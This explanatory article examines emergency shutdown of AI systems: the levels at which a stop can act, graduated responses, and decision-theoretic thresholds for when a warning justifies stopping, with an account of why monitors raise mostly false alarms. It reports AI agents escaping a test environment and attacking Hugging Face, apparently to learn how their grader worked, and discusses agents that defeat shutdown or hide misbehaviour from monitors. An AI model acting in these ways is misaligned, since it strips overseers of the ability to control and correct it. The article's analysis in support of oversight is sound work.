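# Emergency shutdown of AI systems against unknown threats

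## What is an emergency shutdown, and what counts as an unknown threat?

An emergency shutdown is a rapid, deliberate stop of all or part of a system to prevent or limit harm. Oil refineries and chemical plants have automatic shutdowns that close valves when pressure or temperature passes a set limit. Escalators have red stop buttons, trains have emergency brakes, and network administrators can cut a connection when they suspect an intruder. Researchers have studied how to interrupt artificial intelligence (AI) systems since at least 2016, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires a stop button or a similar procedure for high-risk systems. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to take two of its models offline worldwide for 18 days. Rasser (2026) cited that episode in arguing for an intermediate option in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI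 Down*.

Most shutdown equipment guards against dangers that engineers know well. They have seen and counted failures such as broken pumps and overheated reactors, so they can work out how much protection is worth buying. It is disputed whether a shutdown mechanism is also worth having against dangers that nobody has seen yet. People who protect computer networks, industrial plants and now AI systems argue that it is, although no failure data exist to justify its price.

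### Mechanism, trigger, authority and restart

Public debate about AI mostly uses the term "kill switch", which suggests machinery. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Scientific American, September 2026), Hall quoted Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, who described the factory version as one big switch that turns off every machine. Nitzberg said that for AI, the switch is closer to an aspiration than a reality.

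The term "emergency shutdown" combines at least four things. The shutdown mechanism is the equipment, software and procedures that make a stop possible. The trigger is the evidence or condition on which a person or an automatic device starts the stop, such as a pressure reading, a pulled cord or an analyst's report. Authority determines who may act on the trigger, and whose objections they may override. The restart plan states what must be true before the system runs again and who decides that it is. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a study of how the law has handled stopping dangerous machines since the nineteenth century, separates mechanism, authority and trigger in a similar way. He adds the question of whose knowledge counts, since a passenger, a certified operator and a regulator may each see a different part of the danger. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should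 Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers have left most of this unclear for AI.

These parts can fail separately. At Davis station near Boston, in February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. The stop button had the legally required markings, and anyone present was allowed to press it. Surveillance video that Perez describes shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine. The man died ten days later. Perez also recounts an opposite fault, in which the mechanism worked but nothing checked the authority of the person using it. An AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

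To find out which part is usually missing, Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm from a public database. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody could often have intervened, but no one had clear authority. For vehicles, robots and autonomous agents, there was mostly no technical means of stopping the system. Because language models made these judgements, many of them about stops that never happened, the contrast between the two groups is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

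Restarting gets the least attention. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that states who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. Much depends on the system's condition after it stops. Engineers aim for a safe state, in which the stopped system does no further harm, but cutting the power does not always achieve this. A chemical reactor controls heat, pressure and reactive material while it runs, and an abrupt halt can release them, so trained operators shut it down in a set order.

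### How a hosted AI model runs

*The Singapore Consensus (2025)*, a set of AI safety research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, distinguishes an AI model from an AI system. A model is the program that turns inputs into outputs, while a system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. An AI agent makes plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight, for instance by creating files or taking actions on the web.

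Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a model's weights as billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy of the model. Training produces the weights. Running the trained model to produce outputs or actions, called inference, takes far less computing power than training. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this that the sites able to run a given model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those able to train it.

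The best-known chatbots are hosted models, which users reach over a network while the weights stay on the provider's servers. A user types a request into a website or app, or a customer's software sends it through the provider's interface for other programs (an API). The provider checks the account and may filter the text. The request then goes to a data centre, where specialised chips hold the weights in memory and compute the answer piece by piece, and the answer is sent back over the network. Many servers hold copies of the same weights, so the service can continue if one machine fails. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines.

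An agent also needs a separate program to carry out the model's requests. Perez explains that a model asked to send an email produces only a request to send it, and the program, which holds the password to the mail account, sends it. That program usually runs on servers owned by a different firm from the one running the model. Ansari (2026) makes a similar point about people in *Beyond Training*: the developer who trains a model is often not the deployer who serves it, and neither of them is the user who sends the queries. When something goes wrong, "the AI" may therefore be spread across machines owned by several companies.

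### Levels of intervention

Each component in that chain is a place to intervene. *AI Kill Switches* sorts the possible interventions by level, from the physical hardware up to the software and communications that let an AI system act. Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and three colleagues published it in November 2026 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Every level has one or more owners, meaning whoever has the technical control to carry out a stop. An owner need not be the company that developed the model. The table below follows this approach, with owners and actions drawn from Perez's list of stopping sites and the work of Colgan and colleagues.

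| Level | Who controls it | A narrow action | A broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model provider | Divert requests on one dangerous subject to a weaker model | Stop all inference, including the provider's own use |
| User access | Model provider or cloud provider | Suspend one account | Withdraw the model from every user |
| Agent software | Deployer or cloud operator | Revoke one password or cut off one tool | Shut down the server that runs the agent's program |
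| Network | Internet carriers, exchanges and data-centre operators | Block one internet address | Cut the connections between many addresses |
| Chips and data centre | Data-centre operator; for grid power, also the utility | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the whole data centre |

Level and breadth are separate choices. Disconnecting one chip acts on hardware but may inconvenience nobody, while withdrawing a model from every user requires no action on hardware but interrupts every business that relies on the model. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader actions cause more collateral damage, and they match the action to the incident. Blocking an address or restricting access may be enough to stop a malicious customer of a commercial model. An agent that has escaped its test environment without its deployer noticing may call for several broad actions by several owners at once. Whoever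 gives the order has to know where the incident originates, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, whom to call, and how to check that the measure worked.

A graduated response is a series of measures, ranging from limiting one user or task to stopping the whole system. Colgan and colleagues set out six steps: monitoring, voluntarily disconnecting from the network together with revoking credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the facility, compelling network firms to disconnect it, and cutting electricity from the grid. Cutting electricity comes last because it is the least precise and costliest measure. Colgan and colleagues consider it weak even as a last resort, since data centres have backup power. None of these steps undoes what an agent has already done, such as sending messages or making payments.

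### Three grades of unknown threat

An unknown threat is one with no recorded case, no known signature and no measured frequency. A signature is a recognisable trace, such as a fragment of code that antivirus software looks for. A rare threat can still be known. If engineers have measured how often a type of valve sticks, they can plan for it even if it rarely happens.

A record with no warning incidents is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Perez, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, argues that a capable AI system might anticipate which misbehaviour people would catch and engage only in the kinds they would miss. A fall in the number of warning incidents would then mean that the risk had become harder to see. But a harmless system would also produce no incidents, so their absence isn't evidence of hidden danger either.

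The mildest grade of unknown threat is a known kind of attack that uses an unknown method. Defenders of computer networks have long experience of break-ins, so they know roughly what an intruder is after and which machines to isolate, even when they have no signature for the method. According to the office of Rep. Lieu, the sponsor of a shutdown bill in Congress, in July 2026 models being tested at the AI company OpenAI used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet and break into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from.

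More is unknown when a new kind of event affects a familiar system. In 2017, investigators found malware, later known as Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was built to reprogram the safety controllers, which bring the plant to a safe state. The plant's operators understood its chemistry and knew in what order to shut the process down, but failure statistics for valves and sensors could not help them anticipate an intruder who rewrites the controllers' instructions. Perez notes that the malware was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

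Uncertainty is greatest with a new kind of system, and AI agents are the current example. In Perez's comparison, a train resists stopping only through its momentum, while a sufficiently capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. The list of places to intervene is also provisional. Perez counts six places where someone could halt a running agent, but the July incident exposed one he had left out, a shared software repository through which agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating. That incident belongs to two grades, because a new kind of system carried out a familiar kind of attack by an unknown method.

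The grades matter because they disrupt different parts of a shutdown. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* notes that the simple idea of an off switch assumes people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components within their reach, and stop those components without creating a greater hazard. An unknown method of attack mainly delays detection. An event like Triton can disable the mechanism for reaching the safe state, even though that state is known. With a new kind of system, nobody can be sure what the safe state is, which affects the decision whether to stop the system at all.

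### Having a mechanism and using it

Building a shutdown mechanism in advance and using it on a given day are separate decisions that need different justifications. The mechanism would be built before any particular threat appears, so the case for building it rests on the whole range of dangers it might face, and on how long it would take to build once one of them appeared. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) catalogued the tools that governments would need for a coordinated halt to dangerous AI work and concluded that the technology has to exist before anyone needs it. They judged that several of the tools, including chips that verify their own location, lacked even functional prototypes.

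Using a shutdown mechanism immediately disrupts everyone who depends on the system. The decision to use it therefore requires current evidence about that system, including how likely the danger is, what the stop would interrupt, and whether a narrower measure would be enough. The case for building a mechanism doesn't depend on the case for using it, so a person can favour building one and still oppose nearly every proposed use. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and colleagues work, treats building and use as successive steps. It argues that an acceptable future requires the world to develop the ability to monitor and restrict AI development and then, likely, to use it.

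The owner of a shutdown mechanism may be unwilling to use it. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that even where a switch is trivial to build, incentives work against using it, because a shutdown disrupts operations and puts the owner at a competitive disadvantage. Having a mechanism also creates the risk that someone will set it off wrongly. A trigger that fires when there is no danger is a false alarm, and plant engineers call the resulting stop a spurious trip. Perez reports that Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its escalator stop buttons, for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

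In some designs, having a shutdown mechanism is hard to separate from using it. Nitzberg suggested to Hall that data-centre chips could stop working unless they receive a keep-alive signal from the authorities every minute. Many industrial shutdown systems similarly move the plant towards its safe state when they lose power or signal. With a keep-alive signal, the AI system stops by default, so the authorities need fresh evidence to keep it running rather than to shut it down. Perez points out that such a scheme is only as good as the people who renew the permission and the evidence they have.

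## Why build a shutdown mechanism for a threat no one has seen?

Engineers usually add safety equipment after an accident has shown them what to guard against. Building an AI shutdown mechanism before any accident needs another justification, and part of that justification is how long a shutdown could take to arrange. In *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, the campaign group ControlAI imagines a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's AI system. Reaching the right people and persuading them to shut it down could take hours or days, by which time it might be too late. ControlAI therefore wants companies and governments to set up the procedures in advance. Barnett and colleagues fear that governments will not worry enough about dangerous AI to consider halting it until after an emergency.

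These are reasons to build a shutdown mechanism early if anyone builds one at all. They don't establish whether it could work against a danger nobody can describe, or whether it would be worth building.

### Stopping without a diagnosis

Most computer defences depend on recognising an attack. Programmers patch a flaw after someone has found it, and a filter blocks requests that resemble known bad ones. In June 2026 the US government objected to a demonstrated method of bypassing the safeguards on Anthropic's models. Perez recounts that the company trained a filter to block that method. Such a filter offers little assurance against the next bypass.

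Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, explained why security gaps persist. A secure system has to prevent all unauthorised use of information, so to prove a system secure, its designers would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat. In every penetration exercise Saltzer and Schroeder knew of, across many general-purpose systems, users could write programs that reached information they had no right to see.

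Stopping a system requires less knowledge. The person stopping it has to notice that something is wrong, find the machine or account where it is happening, and take away something the activity needs, such as power, a network connection or a password. They don't have to know who is responsible, what method the intruder used, or why. Hugging Face's defenders didn't need this information to protect their own machines when they stopped the July 2026 intrusion, and even the first public account of the cause was wrong. Perez reports that this account described a single AI system straying in pursuit of its test objective. Later investigations found about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on their own message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the program that graded them worked.

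The defenders could protect only their own machines, because the agents were running elsewhere. Rep. Ted Lieu's office states in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) that the models roamed the internet unchecked for four days, targeted a customer of another AI company and used exposed logins to enter at least four public services. OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents. A victim can cut off an attack without knowing its cause, but someone has to identify whose system it is to stop it at the source. Even then, switching off that system may not halt a process that involves several others, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes.

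Engineers still have to diagnose the problem after a shutdown. Until they know roughly what went wrong, they have little basis for judging that a restart is safe. The less familiar the threat, the longer the outage is likely to last. Someone must also decide whether what they have noticed justifies a shutdown, and how strong that evidence must be is a separate problem.

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that regulating general-purpose AI through risk management cannot prevent harm from outcomes nobody can know in advance, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns about the technology. This is a good objection to rules that prescribe a remedy for each listed danger. It is a weaker objection to a shutdown mechanism, which people use to keep harm from growing after it has begun, though it still applies to harm that is complete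 before anyone notices it.

### Safe defaults and a last layer

Saltzer and Schroeder had no method for building a system without flaws, so they offered eight design principles that make flaws fewer and less serious. One of these, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is fail-safe defaults, which means denying access unless a rule permits it. In a large system the designers will have thought too little about some items, and it is safer if those stay closed.

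Their other reason is that errors in rules that grant access are easier to notice than errors in rules that exclude people. When a programmer gets a rule that grants access wrong, it usually locks out a legitimate user, who complains, and somebody fixes it. An error in a rule that excludes people usually means that an intruder can get in, and nobody may notice during normal use.

The keep-alive signal that Nitzberg suggested for data-centre chips applies the same reasoning to running a system, since mistakes would tend to cause unnecessary stops, which people notice. OpenAI adopted a stop-by-default rule after the Hugging Face incident. According to Axios, an AI monitor reads the agents' chain of thought, meaning the reasoning they write out as they work, and alerts staff to anything that looks dangerous. The staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30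 minutes. A person still has to carry out the pause, so the agent keeps running if nobody responds to the alert. OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would not depend on a person responding.

The principle of fail-safe defaults assumes that refusing access is safe. Massacci questions this assumption in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about systems built to store and share information, where a user who fails to get extra access is no worse off than before. Software now also controls heaters, cars and aircraft, where refusing a person control may put them in danger.

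In the Finnish town of Lappeenranta, attackers flooded a heating system's internet connection with traffic. The heaters could not reach their central server, so they kept rebooting to try again until the heating shut down. Residents went through a freezing week before workers disconnected the heaters by hand and reconnected them behind a firewall. Massacci also describes the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019. The pilots tried to override the aircraft's anti-stall software, which was acting on faulty sensor readings. The override failed nine seconds later, and the software put the aircraft into its final dive.

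These cases are evidence against any fixed rule that "off" or "refuse" is the safe state, but not against shutdown mechanisms, because in both of them people needed to stop a piece of software. The heating came back because someone could disconnect the heaters by hand, and the pilots were trying to take control from a program that was crashing their plane. Massacci's examples show that the right default depends on what the system controls. A chatbot that stops answering is mostly an inconvenience, but an AI agent that runs a building's heating can't stop safely until something else takes over the heating. Massacci notes that a US government catalogue of security measures contained an instruction for organisations to select an appropriate failure mode but no guidance on how to select one.

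Every defence can fail, which is why it helps to have several. Suppose a system has three barriers, each of which misses one attack in ten. If they fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. Unknown threats undermine the assumption of independence, because filters built from the same past attacks are likely to miss the same new one. A shutdown mechanism is a valuable last layer because it has different weaknesses. It acts on power, connections or passwords, so its success doesn't depend on whether a request looks suspicious.

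Barnett and colleagues consider this last layer relatively straightforward as long as AI systems are confined to data centres. They also list measures to find escaped systems and keep them from spreading or gathering resources, along with publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with those systems. Perez expects the shutdown to fail sometimes and proposes fallbacks that do not depend on AI.

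A shutdown mechanism also adds a risk, because an intruder who can trigger it can deny the system to every user at once. Saltzer and Schroeder count unauthorised denial of use among the three basic kinds of security violation, alongside stealing and altering information. They also recommend minimising any mechanism that all users depend on, which is a reason to prefer several narrow shutdown mechanisms to one that stops everything.

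### Keeping options open

Economists have a separate argument for measures that can be undone. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied it to the natural environment. Suppose a developer wants to build on a wild valley and nobody knows how much future generations will value it. A developer who waits can still build if the valley turns out to be worth little, but nobody can restore the valley after construction. Waiting therefore has a value beyond the ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, because it lets people act on what they learn later.

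The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more. A shutdown mechanism appears to meet these conditions. Engineers can restart a paused AI service if the alarm proves false, but no one can recall a copy of the weights that has spread across the internet.

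Not every stop is reversible, though. The OECD notes that a policy's costs, like its benefits, can be irreversible, and abruptly halting a chemical reactor can destroy what the operators hoped to save. Investigators may also learn nothing during a pause, in which case they will face the same decision at the end of it, having lost the benefits of running the system in the meantime. In *‘We simply do not know’* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a related difficulty: regulators should in principle weigh the costs of delay against its benefits, but the lack of information that makes them want to delay usually prevents that calculation too. A pause is easier to defend when the people ordering it can say what they expect to find out and roughly how long that will take.

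### A worked example

A simple calculation shows what a shutdown mechanism can be worth before any incident. Suppose a company is deciding whether to deploy an AI system. In the good case, with probability 0.9, deployment earns 10 (say, millions of dollars). In the bad case, with probability 0.1, it loses 200. The expected value, the average result weighted by probability, is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = 9 − 20 = −11. Not deploying is worth zero, so the company should not deploy.

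A shutdown mechanism that stops 80 per cent of bad cases before they do harm would reduce the expected loss from 20 to 4. The expected value of deployment would then rise to 9 − 4 = +5, making deployment worthwhile. This assumes, for simplicity, that the mechanism is free, that it never fires by mistake, and that a bad case stopped in time causes no loss. The company therefore gains from the mechanism when it decides to deploy, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

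The mechanism raises the value of deployment by 16, from −11 to 5. It is worth only 5 to this company, though, because without it a sensible company would not deploy and would get zero. If competition or poor judgement would lead the company to deploy anyway, the mechanism would be worth the full 16.

If the mechanism stops a share *s* of bad cases in time, the expected value of deployment is 9 − 20(1 − *s*), or 20*s* − 11. The company therefore breaks even when the mechanism stops 55 per cent of bad cases in time.

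Stopping a bad case 80 per cent of the time is harder than it sounds, because somebody has to notice it, somebody has to decide to act early enough, and the equipment has to work. If each of these steps independently succeeds 80 per cent of the time, all three succeed 51 per cent of the time, which is below the break-even rate. Each would have to succeed about 93 per cent of the time to give 80 per cent overall.

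Suppose the company believes the rate is 80 per cent, but it is actually 40. The company deploys because it expects a value of +5, but the real expected value is −3. Without a mechanism, it would not have deployed and would have lost nothing. An overrated mechanism can therefore leave people worse off than having none, because it leads to deployments that should not happen.

One objection is that a shutdown mechanism could make people feel safer than they are. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that a narrow focus on protection mechanisms, especially ones that seem impossible to defeat, may lead to "false confidence in the system as a whole". *Dead switches as AI safety tools*, a post on the forum LessWrong in favour of AI off-switches, reports that sceptics worry a carelessly built switch would breed a false sense of security. They would rather see the effort go into making AI systems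 pursue the goals people intend. The post accepts the risk but still supports the switch.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the company would do without the mechanism. If it would have held the system back, mistaking a 40 per cent effective mechanism for an 80 per cent effective one leaves it 3 worse off. If it would have deployed anyway, the same mechanism improves its position from −11 to −3. The objection is therefore strongest when a mechanism is used to justify releasing a system that would otherwise stay in the laboratory, and weak when the system is already in use and nobody intends to withdraw it.

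One remedy is to rely only on a mechanism's measured performance. ControlAI proposes regular drills, such as a five-minute shutdown of all advanced AI services every six months, with penalties for companies that don't comply. It compares them to the hourly test messages on the Moscow–Washington hotline. Drills would help because faults in emergency equipment, like the unwanted access paths that worried Saltzer and Schroeder, tend to stay hidden during normal use. But a scheduled drill measures only whether the equipment works and how quickly. It reveals little about whether anyone would notice an unfamiliar danger in time, so a company that has passed every drill still doesn't know its stopping rate against threats nobody has seen. The company could instead deploy a system only if doing so would be worthwhile even at a stopping rate well below the one it hopes for.

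### When nobody knows the probabilities

This argument assumes a probability of 0.1 without evidence, and a critic could fairly reply that invented numbers prove nothing. Economists call it Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, when people can identify the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Sunstein gives the example of the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within the next 50 years, and asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10, 20, 40 and 60 per cent.

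Milton Friedman denied that situations with unknown probabilities are special, since we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein answers that one could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. Such choices give no reason to think the inferred probabilities are accurate.

A better reply is to check whether the decision depends on the probability of the bad case. The table below repeats the example with different probabilities and leaves everything else unchanged.

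| Probability of the bad case | Expected value with no mechanism | Expected value if 80% of bad cases are stopped | Break-even stopping rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +5.8 | +9 | None needed |
| 5% | −0.5 | +7.5 | 5% |
| 10% | −11 | +5 | 55% |
| 20% | −32 | 0 | 80% |
| 30% | −53 | −5 | 88% |

The probability of the bad case strongly affects whether to deploy, but it has less effect on whether to have the mechanism. Suppose the mechanism costs 1 rather than nothing. For a company that is free to stay out, it is worth its cost at any probability between about 0.6 and 18 per cent. Below that range, the bad case is too unlikely to justify the expense. Above it, the company should not deploy, because even a mechanism that is 80 per cent effective cannot make deployment worthwhile. If deployment will happen regardless, the mechanism is worth its cost at any probability above about 0.6 per cent.

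Sunstein recommends this kind of reasoning, called break-even analysis, when uncertainty is bounded. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should adopt it even without knowing where in that range the benefits fall. The method fails when the possible values fall on both sides of the break-even point and nobody can say which side is more likely. A company that could not rule out a 30 per cent chance of the bad case would face this problem when deciding whether to deploy. The loss of 200 and the stopping rate are also invented, and the case for the mechanism depends on their being roughly right.

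### Precaution against catastrophe

When even break-even analysis fails, some philosophers and lawyers turn to the precautionary principle. It has many wordings, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* includes two influential ones. Governments agreed at Rio de Janeiro in 1992 not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. A group of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists went further at the Wingspread conference in 1998, calling for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens to harm health or the environment, even before scientists have fully established cause and effect.

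The Rio wording of the precautionary principle gives a shutdown mechanism some support but requires it to be cost-effective, which is the point in dispute. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that stronger wordings, which forbid risky steps without proof of safety, forbid every option, because even doing nothing creates some risk. If hospitals and air traffic controllers rely on an AI service, a strict precautionary rule would forbid both running the service and turning it off, since an emergency shutdown is also risky. A 2026 Washington Examiner piece is titled *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, and similar fears arose in the debate over an internet kill switch.

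Defenders of precaution reply by restricting it to cases where one option's worst outcome is far worse than the others'. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose argument Sunstein discusses in *‘We simply do not know’*, begins with two gambles. One gives you either $100 or a bullet, and the other gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, the second looks wiser. This choice follows the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

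Gardiner takes his conditions for using the rule from John Rawls. The chooser must have no reliable probabilities, care little about the gains given up by playing safe, and find the worst outcome of the alternatives hardly acceptable. Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible, so a merely imaginable disaster does not count.

The precautionary case for building a shutdown mechanism can rest on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A mechanism that nobody needs wastes money, and an intruder or a careless official might set it off and cause an outage. Without one, people may have no means of interrupting a disaster. If the worst outage is much less bad than the worst uninterrupted disaster, maximin favours building the mechanism. The comparison is much closer when deciding whether to use it, because the damage from a broad shutdown is then certain or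 nearly so. If the AI system runs a hospital, shutting it down could do more harm than leaving it running.

Sunstein also worries that a rule with such conditions is trivial. Nobody needs a principle to justify removing a risk of catastrophe when almost nothing is lost by removing it, and real precautions usually sacrifice a great deal. Eliminating the worst outcomes of AI altogether would, he writes, mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He had earlier argued in *Maximin* (2020) that the rule is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", though attractive under limited conditions. But his worry applies much more strongly to a ban on AI than to a shutdown mechanism, because a ban gives up the gains at once, while a mechanism lets people keep collecting them until someone stops the system. If the mechanism is cheap and rarely fires by mistake, it comes close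 to meeting Rawls's requirement that little be lost by playing safe.

A more technical criticism comes from decision theory. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends results by Martin Peterson which show that some exact versions of the precautionary principle contradict other reasonable rules of choice. In one version, you must reject whichever act is more likely to lead to catastrophe, and if two acts are equally likely to do so, neither rules out the other. Two shutdown mechanisms might be equally likely to fail in a catastrophe, while one causes fewer ordinary outages. The precautionary rule then allows either mechanism, but the ordinary rule that bad outcomes should be less likely, other things being equal, allows only the one with fewer outages. Stewart proves that the conflict remains even when people cannot compare every pair of probabilities or outcomes.

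A defender can avoid this contradiction by applying precaution first and using ordinary costs to break ties, and Stewart allows that some would drop the clause about equally likely catastrophes. He proves a second result without that clause, using a weakened form of the idea that a large enough gain can justify a small enough increase in the chance of catastrophe. Someone who rejects that idea entirely has to pay any price for the slightest reduction in the danger, which few people would accept when buying a shutdown mechanism or anything else. Precaution can therefore be one consideration, but it can't replace comparing costs.

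Sunstein gives a practical reason for the same conclusion. In his example, a society faces 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and can remove each one at high cost. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for serious dangers that are likely to occur. A shutdown mechanism partly avoids this problem because its owners pay once for something that can interrupt many different dangers. But each shutdown causes further losses, and if they stopped the system for every catastrophe they could not rule out, it would hardly ever run.

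## How strong must a warning be before a shutdown is justified?

Waiting for proof of danger would often mean stopping an AI system too late. At some probability of danger between bare suspicion and proof, stopping starts to have a lower expected loss than continuing. Weather forecasters have used a formula for this threshold since at least the 1960s to decide when a storm or frost is likely enough to justify precautions. With just one extra term, the formula also covers emergency shutdowns.

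### The stopping threshold

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, by Roulston and Smith, uses Aesop's fable to explain when a warning justifies action. Each time the villagers respond to the boy's cry, six of them lose an hour's work, worth $60 in total, whether or not there is a wolf. If a wolf comes and nobody responds, the village loses three sheep, worth $600 in total. The expected loss from ignoring the cry is $600 multiplied by the probability of a wolf, so the villagers should respond whenever that probability exceeds 60/600, or 10 per cent. In general, people should act when *p* > *C*/*L*, where *p* is the probability of danger, *C* is the cost of acting and *L* is the loss that acting would prevent.

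This version assumes that villagers who respond always save the sheep. An emergency shutdown may come too late to prevent all the harm, so the formula needs a further term, *e*, for the share of the loss that stopping prevents. Carrying on costs *pL* on average. Stopping costs *C*, plus the part of the loss that happens anyway, which is *p*(1 − *e*)*L* on average. Stopping is cheaper when *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to:

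*p* > *C*/(*eL*)

Suppose that stopping a large AI service costs $500 million and that the danger would do $100 billion of damage. If stopping prevents half the damage, the threshold probability that the danger is real is $500 million divided by $50 billion, or 1 per cent. If it prevents only 5 per cent of the damage, perhaps because copies of the system are running elsewhere, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. If it prevents less than 0.5 per cent, stopping costs more than it saves even when the danger is certain. The cost, *C*, should include any harm done by the shutdown itself. If hospitals depended on the service and stopping it cost $10 billion, the threshold for a shutdown that prevents half the damage would be 20 per cent.

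The figures are invented, and nobody can supply exact ones for an unknown threat. The formula still helps identify what people disagree about. Two officials who both accept a 3 per cent chance of danger may disagree about a shutdown only because one thinks it would come too late. A law that allows a shutdown on "reasonable" or "clear" evidence implies some value of *p*, even if its drafters never chose one.

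Most shutdowns by an owner who follows the rule will be unnecessary. If the threshold is 1 per cent, a warning that just reaches it will be a false alarm 99 times in 100. Roulston and Smith calculate that, in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, up to 90 per cent of the boy's warnings could be false alarms even if he judged every one correctly. An unnecessary shutdown is therefore weak evidence that someone made a mistake. A better test is whether the estimates were reasonable when the owner acted.

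The rule compares stopping now with never stopping, but responders can often investigate first. Suppose the service with the 1 per cent threshold faces a 2 per cent chance of danger. Stopping at once prevents $1 billion of damage on average and costs $500 million, a net gain of $500 million. If an hour's investigation would settle whether the danger is real, the company could wait and pay for a shutdown only in the 2 per cent of cases that need one, though the shutdown would come an hour later. If the later stop still prevented 40 per cent of the damage, waiting would gain about $790 million on average, more than stopping at once. If it prevented only 10 per cent, waiting would gain $190 million, and the company should stop at once.

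In this example, stopping immediately and checking first break even if a late stop would prevent about a quarter of the damage. Weak evidence can therefore justify an immediate stop when the danger moves fast, while a slower danger leaves time to check. Few investigations reach a conclusion within an hour, so waiting is less attractive than the example suggests. OpenAI, which decided in June 2026 not to stop a run, now limits such checks to 30 minutes.

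### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

To apply the threshold, someone has to estimate *p*, usually from an alarm. Axelsson distinguishes two ways of detecting intruders in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Signature detection looks for behaviour already listed as bad. It is quick but tends to miss anything not on the list. In a large test for the US military research agency DARPA, such systems' detection rates fell sharply for new attacks. Anomaly detection treats everything unusual as suspect. An unknown threat has no signature, so defenders have to look for it as an anomaly. But much harmless activity is also unusual, and patient intruders can gradually train the detector to accept their behaviour as normal.

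Axelsson's main argument is that when intrusions are rare, even a detector with a low false alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. He imagines a small computer installation that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector that catches both intrusions but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless events will raise about 100 false alarms a day, so only about 2 per cent of its alarms will be real. For two-thirds of them to be real, it could wrongly flag only one harmless event in 100,000. The anomaly detectors in the published tests he reviewed had false alarm rates at least ten times higher than that. Detectors have changed a great deal since 2000, but the same arithmetic still applies. People who hear that a test is 99 per cent accurate tend to forget how rare its target is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

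The same calculation works for AI agents. Suppose that one in 100,000 runs is dangerous, where a run is one task that an agent carries out from start to finish, and that a monitor catches 99 per cent of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. In ten million runs, the monitor would flag 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about 1 per cent of its alarms (99 of some 10,100) would be real. In general, the probability that an alarm is real is *bd*/(*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the share of runs that are dangerous, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate.

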